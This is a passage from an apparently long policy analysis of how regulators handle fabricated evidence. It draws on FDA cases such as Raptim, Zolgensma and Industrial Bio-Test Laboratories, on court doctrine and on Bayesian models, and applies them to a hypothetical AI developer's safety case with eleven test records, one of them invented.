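A 2019 study by Garmendia and colleagues seems at first to contradict the FDA's conclusion. They recalculated 22 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, without the data from ARISTOTLE. Results changed in 10 of the 22. Of the 99 calculations in them, 32 led to a different conclusion, and in 31 of those the evidence no longer favoured apixaban. Owen and Abrams (2019) cited the results in a letter to The BMJ. A correction, *Coding Errors in Study of Meta-analyses With Falsified Data in the Results* (2020), later raised the study's percentages without changing its main conclusions.

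But leaving out ARISTOTLE also removes the data from sites the FDA had not questioned, which had enrolled most of the patients. Taking 18,000 patients out of a pooled analysis widens the confidence intervals whether or not any of the data are false. An interval that was entirely below 1 may then include 1, in which case the evidence no longer favours the drug. The study therefore shows how heavily the meta-analyses depended on ARISTOTLE, but not that the altered records had made apixaban look better than it was.

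Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer objected to the study on similar grounds. They told Reuters Health that the falsification had affected one site and had happened after the study report was complete (Emery, 2019, *Tainted Research Repeatedly Re-Used to Assess Drug Effectiveness*). The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but the FDA's calculations also support their claim that the falsification did not affect the result.

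Owen and Abrams argued for caution, pointing out that without ARISTOTLE, one large meta-analysis's comparison of standard-dose apixaban with warfarin would depend on a Japanese trial with 222 patients and three strokes or embolisms. If the false data had biased ARISTOTLE, they wrote, the pooled results would be biased too. They disclosed consulting fees for this work from Daiichi Sankyo, which sells a competing drug. López-López and colleagues, who had written the meta-analysis, replied that leaving out all of ARISTOTLE would discard valid information from 17,358 patients.

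Owen and Abrams were right that relying so heavily on one trial is risky, but replacing that trial with one of 222 patients would make the estimate much less precise. The FDA's approach of removing only the suspect sites seems better, provided it identified those sites correctly.

### Zolgensma

Tracing what depends on a false record is harder when the record comes from a different kind of study. On 24 May 2019, the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for children under two with spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of infant death. On 28 June, AveXis, the Novartis subsidiary that made the drug, told the agency that somebody had manipulated data from animal tests in the drug's application.

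The FDA decided that AveXis's treatment should stay on the market. The agency explained in its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* that its concerns covered only a small portion of the product-testing data, which AveXis had used to support developing its production process. The manipulated data did not change the agency's favourable view of the trials in children. The FDA was still investigating what the manipulation meant for its scientific review and said it might amend the published review.

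The manipulated data came from a test in mice, but they could still change how reviewers interpreted the first human trial and other animal studies, according to Xconomy's *FDA: Despite “Manipulated” Data, $2M Gene Therapy Should Stay on Market*. If a mouse test measures the strength of each batch, for instance, an error in it could mislead doctors about the dose that patients in an early trial received. The children would still have survived, but the FDA might be wrong about which dose had kept them alive.

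The agency therefore decided to keep the treatment on the market before it had finished tracing the effects of the false data. That was reasonable for a treatment for dying infants, because the trials directly measured what happened to the children and a withdrawal could have led to deaths. The same decision would be harder to defend for a product that nobody needed urgently.

The FDA also kept punishment separate. Dyer (2019) reported in the BMJ that the agency strongly criticised AveXis for not telling it about the manipulation until after the approval, although the company had known beforehand. The FDA said that it might seek civil or criminal penalties, which it could do without taking the treatment away from children.

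The main weakness in the FDA's reasoning is that AveXis had also submitted the clinical data. Finding no sign of manipulation in those data is reassuring only to the extent that somebody looked for it. The hospitals that treated the children would normally have their own records, which the FDA could compare with the company's, but the agency did not mention doing so in its statement.

### Raptim

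Raptim Research, a contract laboratory in Navi Mumbai, India, tried to defend itself by removing data and reanalysing the rest, but the FDA rejected the result. Drug companies hired Raptim to show that their products were bioequivalent to existing ones, meaning that the body absorbs the drug at about the same rate and to the same extent. In its in vitro studies (outside the body), the laboratory measured how much of a drug passed through donated human skin. It also ran in vivo studies, in which people took the drug.

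FDA inspectors visited Raptim in April 2023, and the agency then analysed the laboratory's data. It found nearly identical results for skin from different donors in studies Raptim had carried out for different companies. With very few exceptions, the measurements in each matching pair differed by less than 20 percent, and many differed by less than 10 percent. Under Raptim's own procedures, a difference of less than 20 percent counted as a successful repeat measurement of the same sample. Yet results for pieces of skin from a single donor varied widely. The FDA suspected that Raptim had reused or reanalysed skin whose results it already knew, and had recorded it as coming from a different donor.

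Raptim replied that only 14 of the results were similar. It recalculated one of the studies without them and found that the drug still met the standard for bioequivalence. The FDA answered in a letter of 27 March 2025 that excluding apparently falsified data "does not resolve the underlying issue" (FDA, 2025). Raptim had not explained how the matching results arose, so the agency could not tell whether the 14 were the only false ones. An outside audit had found no record of anyone reusing samples, but the FDA said it would not expect a laboratory to document how it falsified data.

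The FDA rejected all of Raptim's in vitro studies but left the in vivo studies open to review. It had serious concerns about those too, because Raptim had sometimes discarded valid measurements and repeated the analysis, which made the agency suspect that staff were testing until they got the result they wanted. But Faegre Drinker's *FDA Identifies Data Quality and Study Conduct Concerns With Raptim Research* pointed out that the agency did not allege that the laboratory had falsified the in vivo data.

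Raptim had also recalculated some of the in vivo results, using the original measurements or leaving out the affected ones, and reported that the drugs still passed. FDA responded by asking for the complete data set and a list of the measurements Raptim had excluded. The agency seems to have been willing to consider a recalculation where it suspected poor methods, but not where it had found fabrication that the laboratory would not explain.

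The drug companies could still win or keep approval for their products. In a notice on 28 March, FDA (2025) told them to repeat Raptim's in vitro studies at another laboratory if those studies were essential for approval. Companies whose drugs were already approved had 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies within a year or ask the agency to withdraw the approval. For the in vivo studies, a company could justify relying on the existing data, reanalyse the samples or run a new study.

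Meanwhile, the affected drugs remained on sale. The FDA had no information suggesting that they were unsafe or ineffective, but it gave certain generics a "BX" rating, which means the evidence is insufficient to show that the drug can replace the brand-name version. Doctors could still prescribe these drugs, but the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them automatically. The agency had withdrawn the claim that depended most directly on Raptim's data.

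### Applying the method to the eleven records

In the eleven-record case, the result depends on what the tests measured. Suppose all eleven measured the same danger, each with 400 different attempts to make the model help with a cyberattack, and the safety case reports no failures in 4,400 attempts. The regulator will allow the release if the model fails in no more than 1 percent of attempts.

Removing the invented record leaves ten records, with 4,000 attempts and no failures. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Removing the record therefore makes almost no difference to that limit, which rises from 0.07 percent to 0.075 percent.

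As the worst plausible case, the regulator might assume that the model would have failed 30 of the 400 attempts in the missing test. The failure rate over all eleven tests would then be 30 out of 4,400, or about 0.7 percent, which is still below the limit. But if a second record were also invented and hid another 30 failures, the rate would be about 1.4 percent, which is above the limit, and the safety case would fail.

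Suppose instead that each test covered a different danger and the developer claims the model is safe against all eleven. Removing one record leaves no evidence about one danger, and perfect results on the other ten cannot replace it. The claim fails even if the regulator fully trusts the remaining records.

The outside laboratory's study could replace the missing test if it covered the same danger, but the monitoring plan could not, because it contains no test results. If the study did not cover that danger, the regulator would have to refuse permission or allow a narrower release. For example, if the missing test concerned what the model does with internet access, the developer might release a version without internet access, provided that the other ten tests also apply to that version.

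### When the regulator does not know which records are false

The calculation with 4,400 attempts relies on ten records being genuine, although the regulator has not checked any of them. The regulator has no good reason to assume that the false record it found on its first check is the only one.

In the ARISTOTLE review, the FDA dealt with this problem by removing every site where the suspect employees had worked. This is much harder when one team produced all the evidence. If the AI regulator removed every record the fabricator could have touched, it might lose all eleven and be left with the laboratory's study and the monitoring plan. Excluding part of the case would then have nearly the same result as rejecting all of it, except that the regulator could still use the laboratory's study.

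Raptim's proposal also shows the danger of letting a developer choose which records to remove. The developer will naturally give up those the regulator has already noticed, and if the rest pass on their own, it has lost nothing by the deception. The regulator should therefore decide for itself which records are suspect, and should have the full data so that it can repeat the calculation.

Defenders of partial exclusion reply that the regulator can remove the known fabrication and discount the remaining records. If it thinks an unchecked record is probably genuine, it can still give that record some weight, though less than before.

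A discount can have a large effect. In the example with 4,400 attempts, the safety case failed if even one more record hid 30 failures. Suppose the regulator gives each of the ten remaining records a 95 percent chance of being genuine, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are genuine is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance falls to about 11 percent. The records are probably not independent, since a person who invents one may invent several. This dependence makes it more likely than these figures suggest that all ten are genuine, but also more likely that many are false if any are.

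The defenders' reply therefore works best when the conclusion would hold even if some records were not genuine. If the model could fail ten times as often and still be safe enough, the file may justify release even when heavily discounted, but the application will fail after even a modest discount if the margin is small.

The regulator also has to choose how much to discount the remaining evidence (discussed in "How far one fabrication discredits the rest"). In the eleven-record case, the choice between 95 and 80 percent could decide the outcome. A regulator that has checked only one of the eleven records has little basis for either figure, and it could learn much more by asking for the computer logs of the other ten tests.

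## The case for suspending the decision and verifying everything again

When a regulator discovers a fabricated record, it usually doesn't know how many others are false, who made them, or what the real results would have been. If it discards only that record, it may approve a product based on other false records that nobody has caught. If it rejects the whole submission, it may throw away good evidence, and it cannot yet tell the developer what to correct. Supporters of re-verification conclude that the regulator should postpone its decision until it has checked all the evidence again.

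Refusal and partial exclusion both require an investigation anyway. Under the FDA's refusal rule, a new application has to identify the false parts of the old one, so someone has to find them first. Partial exclusion starts with a list of the affected records. In the ARISTOTLE trial, the FDA could remove the right sites only because it had learned where the suspect employees had worked.

The FDA's experience with generic drug companies also supports waiting. The agency wrote in 1991 that in most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in a company's applications, further investigation uncovered more in other applications from the same company. It therefore refused to limit its checks to applications where it already had evidence of fraud.

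A calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a product is safe and a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous. Approving a dangerous product would do 100 units of harm, and refusing a safe one would do 20. The expected harm is then 30 units from approving at once (0.3 × 100) and 14 from refusing at once (0.7 × 20). If a check would settle the question and the delay would do only 2 units of harm, the regulator should wait. Even if the check missed a fifth of dangerous products, the expected harm from waiting would be 8 units (2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100), still less than 14. But if the delay did more than 14 units of harm, waiting would be worse than refusing at once, however good the check was.

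### The Application Integrity Policy

The FDA's fraud policy, commonly known as the Application Integrity Policy, has included a written procedure for suspending decisions since 1991. It also contains the refusal rule. The instructions for staff, also titled *Application Integrity Policy*, date from 1998.

The procedure begins with a "wrongful act", which is any act that may subvert the integrity of the agency's review. Wrongful acts include submitting a fraudulent application, bribing an official and making an untrue statement of material fact. They also include submitting data made unreliable by negligence or incompetence. Before suspending review, staff should generally have evidence of a "pattern or practice" of such conduct that raises a significant question about the data. A pattern requires more than one instance, but a single act can be a practice.

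If the problem affects only one application, staff should usually deal with it in the ordinary review, for example by refusing approval. They suspend review under the policy when the ordinary review is inadequate, typically because the problem affects the whole company, such as when its staff are untrustworthy or it has no system for ensuring that submissions are accurate.

Inspectors investigate how far the wrongdoing extends. In the meantime, reviewers don't tell the company what they suspect unless the agency's compliance staff direct them to. If the findings justify a suspension, the director of the FDA centre responsible for the product writes to the company. In the model letter, the director describes the findings, identifies the applications they call into question, and says that the agency will defer scientific review of those applications and of any new ones. The company has ten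 days to say what it intends to do with each application, and it may withdraw some.

Deferral means the FDA's scientists stop working on the affected applications. They may continue to a logical stopping point, but they should not tell the company about any deficiencies they found. Otherwise the company could keep improving its application while the agency was still deciding whether to believe it.

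The FDA then carries out its validity assessment, in which it determines the extent of the wrongdoing, inspects the company and reviews the company's own audit. The assessment may cover everything the company has filed, or only one or two applications if a single employee was wholly responsible and could not have affected any others. When a contractor supplied the false data, the FDA considers whether the company knew or should have known, and whether the same contractor's data appear in other applications.

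Patients may need a product too urgently to wait for everything to be verified again. The FDA can therefore still review an application, and even approve it, if the product could be an important medical advance, is medically necessary or has only one supplier. In 1991 the agency gave AIDS drugs as an example. Staff also continue to handle reports of side effects and changes that make a label more protective, since stopping would endanger people who already take the company's drugs.

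Once the company has finished its corrective work, inspectors return to look for positive evidence that its data are reliable. The local FDA office must confirm in writing that the company has completed an adequate audit, carried out its corrective plan and withdrawn any questionable applications. The centre's director can then lift the suspension, but only for all the affected applications together. Lifting it allows reviewers to resume their scientific assessment but doesn't approve any application.

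### The four corrective steps

The company does much of the work of restoring the FDA's trust, and the policy describes four steps the company will ordinarily need to take. The FDA accepts that the policy doesn't legally oblige anyone to take them, but the agency can keep review suspended until it is satisfied.

The company must cooperate fully with federal investigators to establish the cause and extent of the wrongdoing and its effects on products. The FDA expects managers and staff at every level to take an active part. This cooperation is meant to prove that the company wants investigators to find everything, including records they have not yet questioned.

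The company must also identify everyone who was or may have been involved in the falsification and remove them from authority over matters that the FDA regulates. It need not dismiss them, and the agency suggested reassigning them or placing them on leave. Removal gives the FDA some assurance that the people who falsified the old data will not produce the new data. A companion guide, FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991), advises a company that attributes false data to one laboratory employee to find out whether the employee's supervisor and colleagues took part, and to examine everything that those involved did on other products.

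The third step is a credible internal review to establish which records are false. It should involve an outside consultant who knows the type of product and had no part in the work. The consultant's reports go to the FDA and the company at the same time, so managers cannot soften them first. The consultant should also state how many drafts came before the final report and where they are available.

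A good audit compares records that different people made for different purposes. If a technician's initials appear on a test record, the consultant can ask the technician to confirm them, then check time cards and holiday records to see whether they were at work. Purchase and servicing records can confirm that a machine existed. The consultant can also count the preserved specimens to see whether a study used as many animals as reported. An employee who invented the study would have had to falsify all of these as well. The FDA still checks the consultant's findings itself, and one commenter on the draft policy cited a case in which a consultant had missed false statements.

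Finally, the chief executive or an equivalent officer signs a commitment to a corrective plan, usually in a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces) or an agreement. In the plan, the company has to analyse the audit's findings, name the people responsible for each correction, set dates and create an ethics programme. The FDA acknowledged that no plan can rule out further fraud. The signature is meant to prove that the company's leaders know what went wrong and have accepted responsibility for preventing it from happening again.

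The plan mainly concerns data that the company has yet to produce, so a regulator could reasonably finish judging an existing file before every part of the plan is in place. The FDA allowed for this by saying it would decide case by case how much of a company's retraining and new documentation had to be complete before it accepted the data in an application.

### Ranbaxy and the length of suspensions

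Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, received its letter on 24 February 2009. In August 2026, the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* still included the company, at Paonta Sahib in northern India. The list shows that the process has not ended but gives no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Ranbaxy failed to satisfy the agency or stopped trying.

Ranbaxy is one of five firms that the FDA has added since April 2003, when the list's published history begins.

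| Firm | Added | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Products Corporation | March 2004 | September 2005 | 1 year 6 months |
| Plus Orthopedics | April 2004 | September 2007 | 3 years 5 months |
| Applied Biotech | March 2005 | July 2010 | 5 years 4 months |
| Ranbaxy Laboratories | February 2009 | Still listed in August 2026 | 17 years 6 months |
| Hill Dermaceuticals | October 2011 | December 2021 | 10 years 2 months |

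These are long periods for a supposedly temporary measure. The FDA doesn't regard a suspension as a final decision, so a company can spend years unable to get a product approved without receiving a formal ruling on its application.

The agency causes some of the delay itself. In 1991 it declined to set a timetable for reinspecting companies, saying that the timing would depend on its priorities and on each company's progress. Gibbs, a lawyer writing for medical device manufacturers, complained in *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You* (2005) that months could pass between the approval of a corrective plan and the end of a suspension. He wanted the FDA to lift a suspension as soon as the outside auditor was satisfied and the plan was adequate. He had heard that every device company that reached the final inspection had then left the list. The inspection may be unnecessary, but companies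 may also do the work properly because they know that inspectors are coming.

A regulator could keep the inspection and still set deadlines for both sides. If the developer did not authenticate its records by a fixed date, the regulator would refuse the application, and the developer would at least have a decision to challenge. If the developer met its deadline, the regulator would have to inspect within a set time or publish its reasons for waiting longer.

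### Broad triggers and rare public use

In August 2026 the FDA's list contained eleven firms, five of which had gone out of business, and the agency had added none since October 2011. Fabrication continued, but the FDA dealt with Mid-Link, SDWH and Raptim by writing to the laboratories and rejecting their data. The list may understate how often the agency suspends reviews, because Gibbs reported that the FDA's device centre frequently placed unpublished "integrity holds" on particular applications. There are few public cases for judging how well the procedure works.

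Gibbs also objected that the criteria for suspension are too flexible. The FDA can suspend a company's applications because a few employees are badly trained, and it usually does so without warning or a hearing. He doubted that the agency had the legal power to stop reviewing a sound application because another contained questionable data. The FDA had answered similar complaints in 1991, saying that deferring review was not a sanction, that it would try to notify applicants, and that its centres could hear a company first but did not have to.

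The broad criteria are easier to defend than the lack of a hearing. Incompetent testers can produce data as unreliable as invented data, and a regulator needs less evidence to justify a check than a refusal. But a suspension that lasts for years can hurt a company as much as a refusal, so the company should have a chance to explain itself. Gibbs argued that a week's notice would do the public no harm. At Hamaoka, though, Chubu rewrote data after the regulator started asking questions. A regulator could avoid that risk by copying the records first and hearing the company afterwards.

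### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Re-verification protects people less when a product is already on sale, as American and Canadian regulators found with pesticides.

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the early 1970s. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 percent of all tests done in the country's private laboratories. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without saying so. A laboratory assistant testified that in studies of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, he had watched his superior make up missing body weights "out of his head". In 1976, the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to scrutinise others.

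A British minister told Parliament that in 1978 the US authorities had listed 123 products whose registration (permission to sell) depended partly on IBT's work (Hansard, 1987). When asked for a list of the pesticides affected in Britain, he replied that a full answer would cost too much. From late 1979, pathologists from the FDA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Canada and Sweden audited IBT's studies, according to The Amicus Journal (1983).

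EPA reviewers first checked whether the raw data supported each final report. If it did, they checked whether the study met the agency's scientific guidelines. They also searched everything on file about each pesticide to find out which invalid studies the manufacturer needed to replace.

Most of IBT's studies seem to have been invalid, although the published figures are hard to reconcile. According to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an article highly critical of the EPA, the agency accepted at a meeting with industry and Canadian officials that more than 80 percent of IBT's results were invalid. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* reported in July 1983 that the EPA had found 801 IBT tests on 140 chemicals invalid. The newspaper's wording suggests that every test on those chemicals failed, so 801 may be the number of tests the agency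 reviewed, not the number it rejected.

In July 1980 the EPA lifted a moratorium on registration decisions, except where a decision depended on a valid IBT study. Manufacturers would have to replace invalid studies, and the agency would consider cancelling a registration if all the data behind it were invalid. But searching each pesticide's file for substitute studies proved extremely slow. In April 1982 the EPA told manufacturers it would stop searching and assume they had to replace an IBT study unless they persuaded it otherwise. It also stopped reviewing studies that manufacturers had chosen not to audit or had agreed to replace.

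The EPA started by checking the studies itself and ended by making manufacturers show why it should not discard them. Supporters of whole-case rejection would also put the burden of proof on manufacturers, but they would have taken the pesticides off sale in the meantime. Hoffman reported in *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* that in 1981 the EPA asked the manufacturer of Sencor, a weedkiller widely used on corn and soybeans, to repeat false IBT studies. The EPA did not give the makers of 34 pesticides a deadline until July 1983, seven years after the FDA noticed the first inconsistencies. They had 90 days to demonstrate that their products were safe, or promise to do so, or the EPA would suspend its approval. That November, when it set new standards for laboratories, EPA (1983) acknowledged that many products registered on falsified data needed lengthy retesting.

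Canada let existing products stay on the market but restricted new ones. From September 1980, it accepted no new products or wider uses for chemicals that relied on IBT data unless the federal health department agreed in writing, according to Agriculture Canada's *Product Specific Registration (PSR) Policy* (1980). An undated memo from Saskatchewan Environment, the provincial environment department, mentions 89 chemicals whose status still depended on IBT studies and 23, only about a fifth of the total, for which new studies were complete. Testing facilities were "strained to capacity" at that point.

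The IBT case shows why a regulator that orders new checks should decide at the same time what happens to the product in the meantime. Canada's freeze on new uses at least kept new approvals from adding to people's exposure while the tests were repeated. For an AI model already on sale, the regulator could similarly forbid new features or new groups of customers, or order a halt if the missing evidence concerned a severe danger.

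### The procedure in the eleven-record case

When a problem is confined to one application, FDA staff would usually handle it in the ordinary review. But the AI regulator has checked only one of the eleven records, so it has no grounds for thinking the problem is confined to that record and should investigate before it decides.

The regulator would first order the developer to preserve the exact model, the test programs and all the logs, and take copies if the law allowed. It would then tell the developer which record it doubted, stop reviewing the scientific argument and ask who had created each of the eleven records. Those employees would lose their authority over the safety case. They should not run the monitoring plan either, since the regulator would rely on whoever runs it to report bad news after release.

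An outside auditor would look for traces that a real test leaves in separate systems, such as the prompts and the model's replies, the record of which computers ran the test, the bill for computing time and the list of people who logged in. Auditors of drug companies use time cards and purchase records in the same way. The regulator could also ask the outside laboratory directly for its study of the safeguards, to check that the developer had not altered it.

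Suppose the auditor finds complete traces for seven of the ten unchecked records and none for two, and finds that the developer ran the tenth test on an earlier version of the model. The regulator can keep the seven and have somebody repeat the other three tests and run the one that never happened. If the model passes all four, scientific review resumes. If the auditor instead finds that a manager ordered several fabrications, the regulator can refuse the whole application and give the developer specific reasons.

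### Which AI tests can be rerun

Repeating a two-year feeding study on rats takes another two years, but many AI tests can be repeated much faster. In an automated test, a program sends stored prompts to the model, and another program or model scores the replies. If the developer has kept the same model version, settings and tools, an outside tester can often repeat 400 attempts within days. The regulator might then find it easier to repeat all eleven tests than to authenticate ten sets of logs, much as the EPA eventually found it easier to demand new studies than to search for reasons to keep the old ones.

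The tester needs to know it has the right model. A developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from the model's files, and even a tiny change to the files will produce a different fingerprint. The regulator should record this fingerprint before anyone reruns the tests and compare it with the fingerprint of the model the developer releases. Otherwise the developer could train the model to pass the tests and submit that version, or release a different model from the one that passed. The tester also has to keep the model's instructions, safeguards, access to tools and number of tries at each task the same as in the original tests.

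Even then, the results will vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model fails 0.1 percent of the time, a tester who makes 400 independent attempts has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no failures (0.999 to the 400th power). One failure in the rerun is therefore compatible with an honest original result of zero. Thirty failures would suggest a true failure rate of about 7.5 percent, and at that rate the chance of seeing none in 400 attempts would be less than one in a trillion. Unless the settings had changed, the regulator could then be almost certain that the original test had not happened as described.

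Some tests cannot be rerun. If the developer has deleted an early version of the model, nobody can repeat a test of how a dangerous ability developed during training. A test that used live websites or another company's software may give different results once those have changed. If the developer invented its records of incidents in real use, investigators cannot recreate what the model did and will have to look for customers' complaints, messages between employees and other traces.

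Studies with human participants fall in between. A developer might compare novices who use its model with novices who don't, to measure whether the model helps them plan a dangerous experiment. Another team can repeat the study, but it will need new volunteers because the original ones have already learned from the task. Recruiting them and running the study could take months.

Rerunning a test reproduces any weakness in the original, such as attempts to fool the model that were too crude to work. Passing the rerun also doesn't show that anyone ran the test the first time. The regulator should therefore repeat the tests it can and reserve its investigators for the records that nobody can reproduce.

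## How far one fabrication discredits the rest

Until somebody reruns the tests or traces their logs, the regulator has to decide how much to trust the records it hasn't checked. Supporters of whole-case rejection tend to treat one fabricated record as strong evidence against the others, while supporters of partial exclusion tend to treat it as weak evidence. Courts have long faced the same disagreement about witnesses who lie.

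### False in one thing, false in everything

The Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". It comes from an old common-law rule that barred convicted felons from testifying. Perjury was a felony, so jurors had to disregard all the testimony of any witness they found had lied under oath. Some American judges kept this requirement as a mandatory jury instruction, but it never spread widely. When the District of Columbia Court of Appeals decided *Kinard v. United States* (1980), only Georgia still used it.

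Other courts let the jury decide. The model instruction in New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (2013) allows jurors who think a witness knowingly lied about a material fact to believe some of the testimony or disregard all of it.

The judges in *Kinard* abandoned even this milder instruction. A man on trial for attempted theft had wanted the jury to hear it because two store detectives contradicted each other about whether they had discussed the case beforehand. The court said that jurors already know they may disbelieve a liar, and that the instruction could make them think the judge believed a witness had lied. It quoted John Henry Wigmore, an authority on the law of evidence, who called the maxim "worthless" because he thought its strict forms were false and its mild form told jurors nothing new.

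The maxim still matters in American asylum cases, where applicants often have little evidence beyond their own word. In *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael* (2007), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the maxim a discredited doctrine. An immigration judge had suspected an applicant of forging an affidavit because both it and his own statement spelled "diehard" as "die heart". The appeals court pointed out that this spelling is common in Cameroon, his home country. It ordered a new hearing, partly because the judge had not separated material lies from innocent mistakes.

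The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted the maxim in *Li v. Eric Holder, Jr* (2013). Enying Li claimed that she had suffered religious persecution in China and, separately, a forced abortion. She said she was not baptised because new members of her church had to wait six to twelve months, but she had also testified that she attended for nineteen months. The court allowed the immigration authorities to disbelieve both claims because her testimony was the only evidence she had offered for either. It added that the maxim covers only wilful and material falsehoods, and that it permits disbelief but does not require it.

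The two courts disagree less than their language suggests, because both distinguish lies from slips of memory. The Ninth Circuit also said that a judge should not use the maxim against a claim that rests on a fact provable without the witness, such as having two children. The Second Circuit similarly said, in a passage quoted in *Jalloh v. Gonzales*, that one false document may discredit the applicant's other evidence if the applicant is responsible for the document, but only evidence that is neither corroborated nor authenticated. The court in *Mu Lin Chen v. Holder* likewise allowed a judge to suspect documents whose value depends on the applicant's honesty.

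Judges also consider whether the applicant can explain the false document. Under the Board of Immigration Appeals' *In re O-D-* (1998), a counterfeit identity document counts against the entire claim if the applicant does not explain or rebut the finding. Judge Pregerson, dissenting in *Muyenga v. Gonzales*, argued that one fraudulent document does not necessarily make an applicant unbelievable, especially if the applicant did not know it was fraudulent.

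Applied to a safety case, these decisions would let a regulator doubt the unchecked records to the extent that they depend on the honesty of the same people. The decisions give no guidance on how much doubt is reasonable, which is what the regulator most needs to know.

### A model of partly reliable sources

Philosophers of science have worked out how to learn from a source that may not be reliable. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, built a model with four statements, each of which is true or false. In a safety case, they would be:

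- The AI model is safe.
- It would pass a particular test.
- The record of that test is genuine.
- The record shows a pass.

A reliable source in their model always reports the result correctly. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. A person who invents records to win approval will always write down a pass, so *a* is 1. (Bovens and Hartmann assume that *a* is below 1, but the formula below also works at 1.)

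The value of a pass to the regulator depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the pass is if the model is safe than if it is not. Let *p* be the probability that a safe model passes a genuine test, *q* the probability that an unsafe model passes it, and *r* the probability that the record is genuine. The likelihood ratio is then

(*pr* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*qr* + *a*(1 − *r*)).

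If the regulator is certain the record is genuine, the ratio is *p*/*q*. As the regulator's doubt grows, the ratio falls towards 1, and at 1 the pass provides no evidence.

The regulator multiplies the ratio by the odds of safety it gave before seeing the record. If it thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a ratio of 9 would make the odds 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance that the model is safe.

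### The calculation for the eleven records

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI developers fabricate test records, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose fabrication is systemic at 2 percent of developers, where each record has a 50 percent chance of being fabricated. At the other 98 percent, only an occasional employee cheats, and each record has a 1 percent chance of being fabricated.

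The regulator picks one of the eleven records at random and finds that it was invented. The probability of dealing with a systemic fabricator and picking an invented record is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. The probability of dealing with any other developer and picking an invented record is 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098. These are almost equal, so the chance that this developer is a systemic fabricator rises from 2 percent to about 50 percent.

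It matters that the regulator chose the record at random. Suppose instead that a whistleblower pointed the regulator to the false record, and would have come forward if any of the eleven had been false. A systemic fabricator would almost certainly have at least one false record among eleven, but any other developer would have about a 10 percent chance of having one. The probability of systemic fabrication would then be only about 16 percent. A regulator that finds a false record on its first random check should therefore be considerably more worried than one that learns of it from a tip.

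With the random check, the chance that another given record is invented rises from about 2 percent to 26 percent (0.505 × 0.5 + 0.495 × 0.01). Suppose that a safe model passes a genuine test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 10 percent of the time. Before the discovery, the likelihood ratio of one pass was about 8.1. Afterwards it is

(0.257 + 0.743 × 0.95) / (0.257 + 0.743 × 0.10) = 0.963 / 0.332, or about 2.9.

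The ten remaining passes are not independent evidence, because all ten records come from the same developer, and if that developer is a systemic fabricator, all ten are doubtful together. Multiplying ten factors of 2.9, one for each pass, gives roughly 42,000, but this treats each record as if a separate person had decided whether to invent it. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, list this kind of independence among the usual simplifications in such models.

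The regulator should calculate the probability of ten passes separately for each kind of developer and then combine the results. At a systemic fabricator, any given record shows a pass with probability 0.975 if the model is safe and 0.55 if it is unsafe. At other developers, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.109. The regulator raises each probability to the tenth power and then, for safe and unsafe models separately, averages the results across the two kinds of developer, which are about equally likely. The probability of ten passes is about 0.69 if the model is safe and 0.00128 if it is unsafe, a ratio of about 540.

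| | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of systemic fabrication | 2% | about 50% |
| Chance that another given record is invented | 2% | 26% |
| Likelihood ratio of one pass | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of ten passes | about 12,000 | about 540 |

Treating the records as independent also understates the chance that all ten are genuine. Multiplying ten 74 percent chances together gives about 5 percent, but the true figure in this example is about 45 percent, before the regulator takes account of what the records show. There is also about a 48 percent chance that at least three are invented, which leaves about 7 percent for one or two. The regulator is therefore probably looking at either a sound set of records or a badly corrupted one, and a moderate discount on every record would be wrong in both cases.

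Even so, a ratio of 540 would take a regulator from even odds to 99.8 percent confidence that the model was safe. The ratio is this high because even a systemic fabricator ran about half of the tests in this example, and an unsafe model would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. Supporters of partial exclusion might reasonably conclude that one invented record does little harm to a file with ten others, but that conclusion depends on the fabricator leaving any such failure in the file.

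### Why selective faking decides the matter

A fabricator gains little by inventing a pass for a test that the model has already passed, but has an obvious reason to get rid of a failure. Suppose, then, that a systemic fabricator replaces every failure with a pass, and keep the chance of systemic fabrication at about 50 percent. The file of such a developer shows ten passes whether the model is safe or not. Ten passes are now certain at a systemic fabricator, so the only useful information comes from the possibility that the developer isn't one:

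(0.505 + 0.495 × 0.602) / 0.505, or about 1.6.

A regulator that began at even odds and saw the same ten passes would be only about 61 percent confident that the model was safe. The only change is its assumption about how the fabricator chose which results to fake.

The two assumptions differ in how many failures disappear. Someone who invents half of the records at random hides about half of the failures, because genuine tests would have failed in some of those cases. If the fabricator hides three quarters of the failures, the ratio for the ten passes drops from 540 to about 19. At 90 percent it is about 4, so a fabricator can make the file nearly worthless without hiding every failure.

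Different estimates of how common systemic fabrication is make much less difference:

| Starting chance of systemic fabrication | Chance after one invented record | Ten passes, records invented at random | Ten passes, every failure replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
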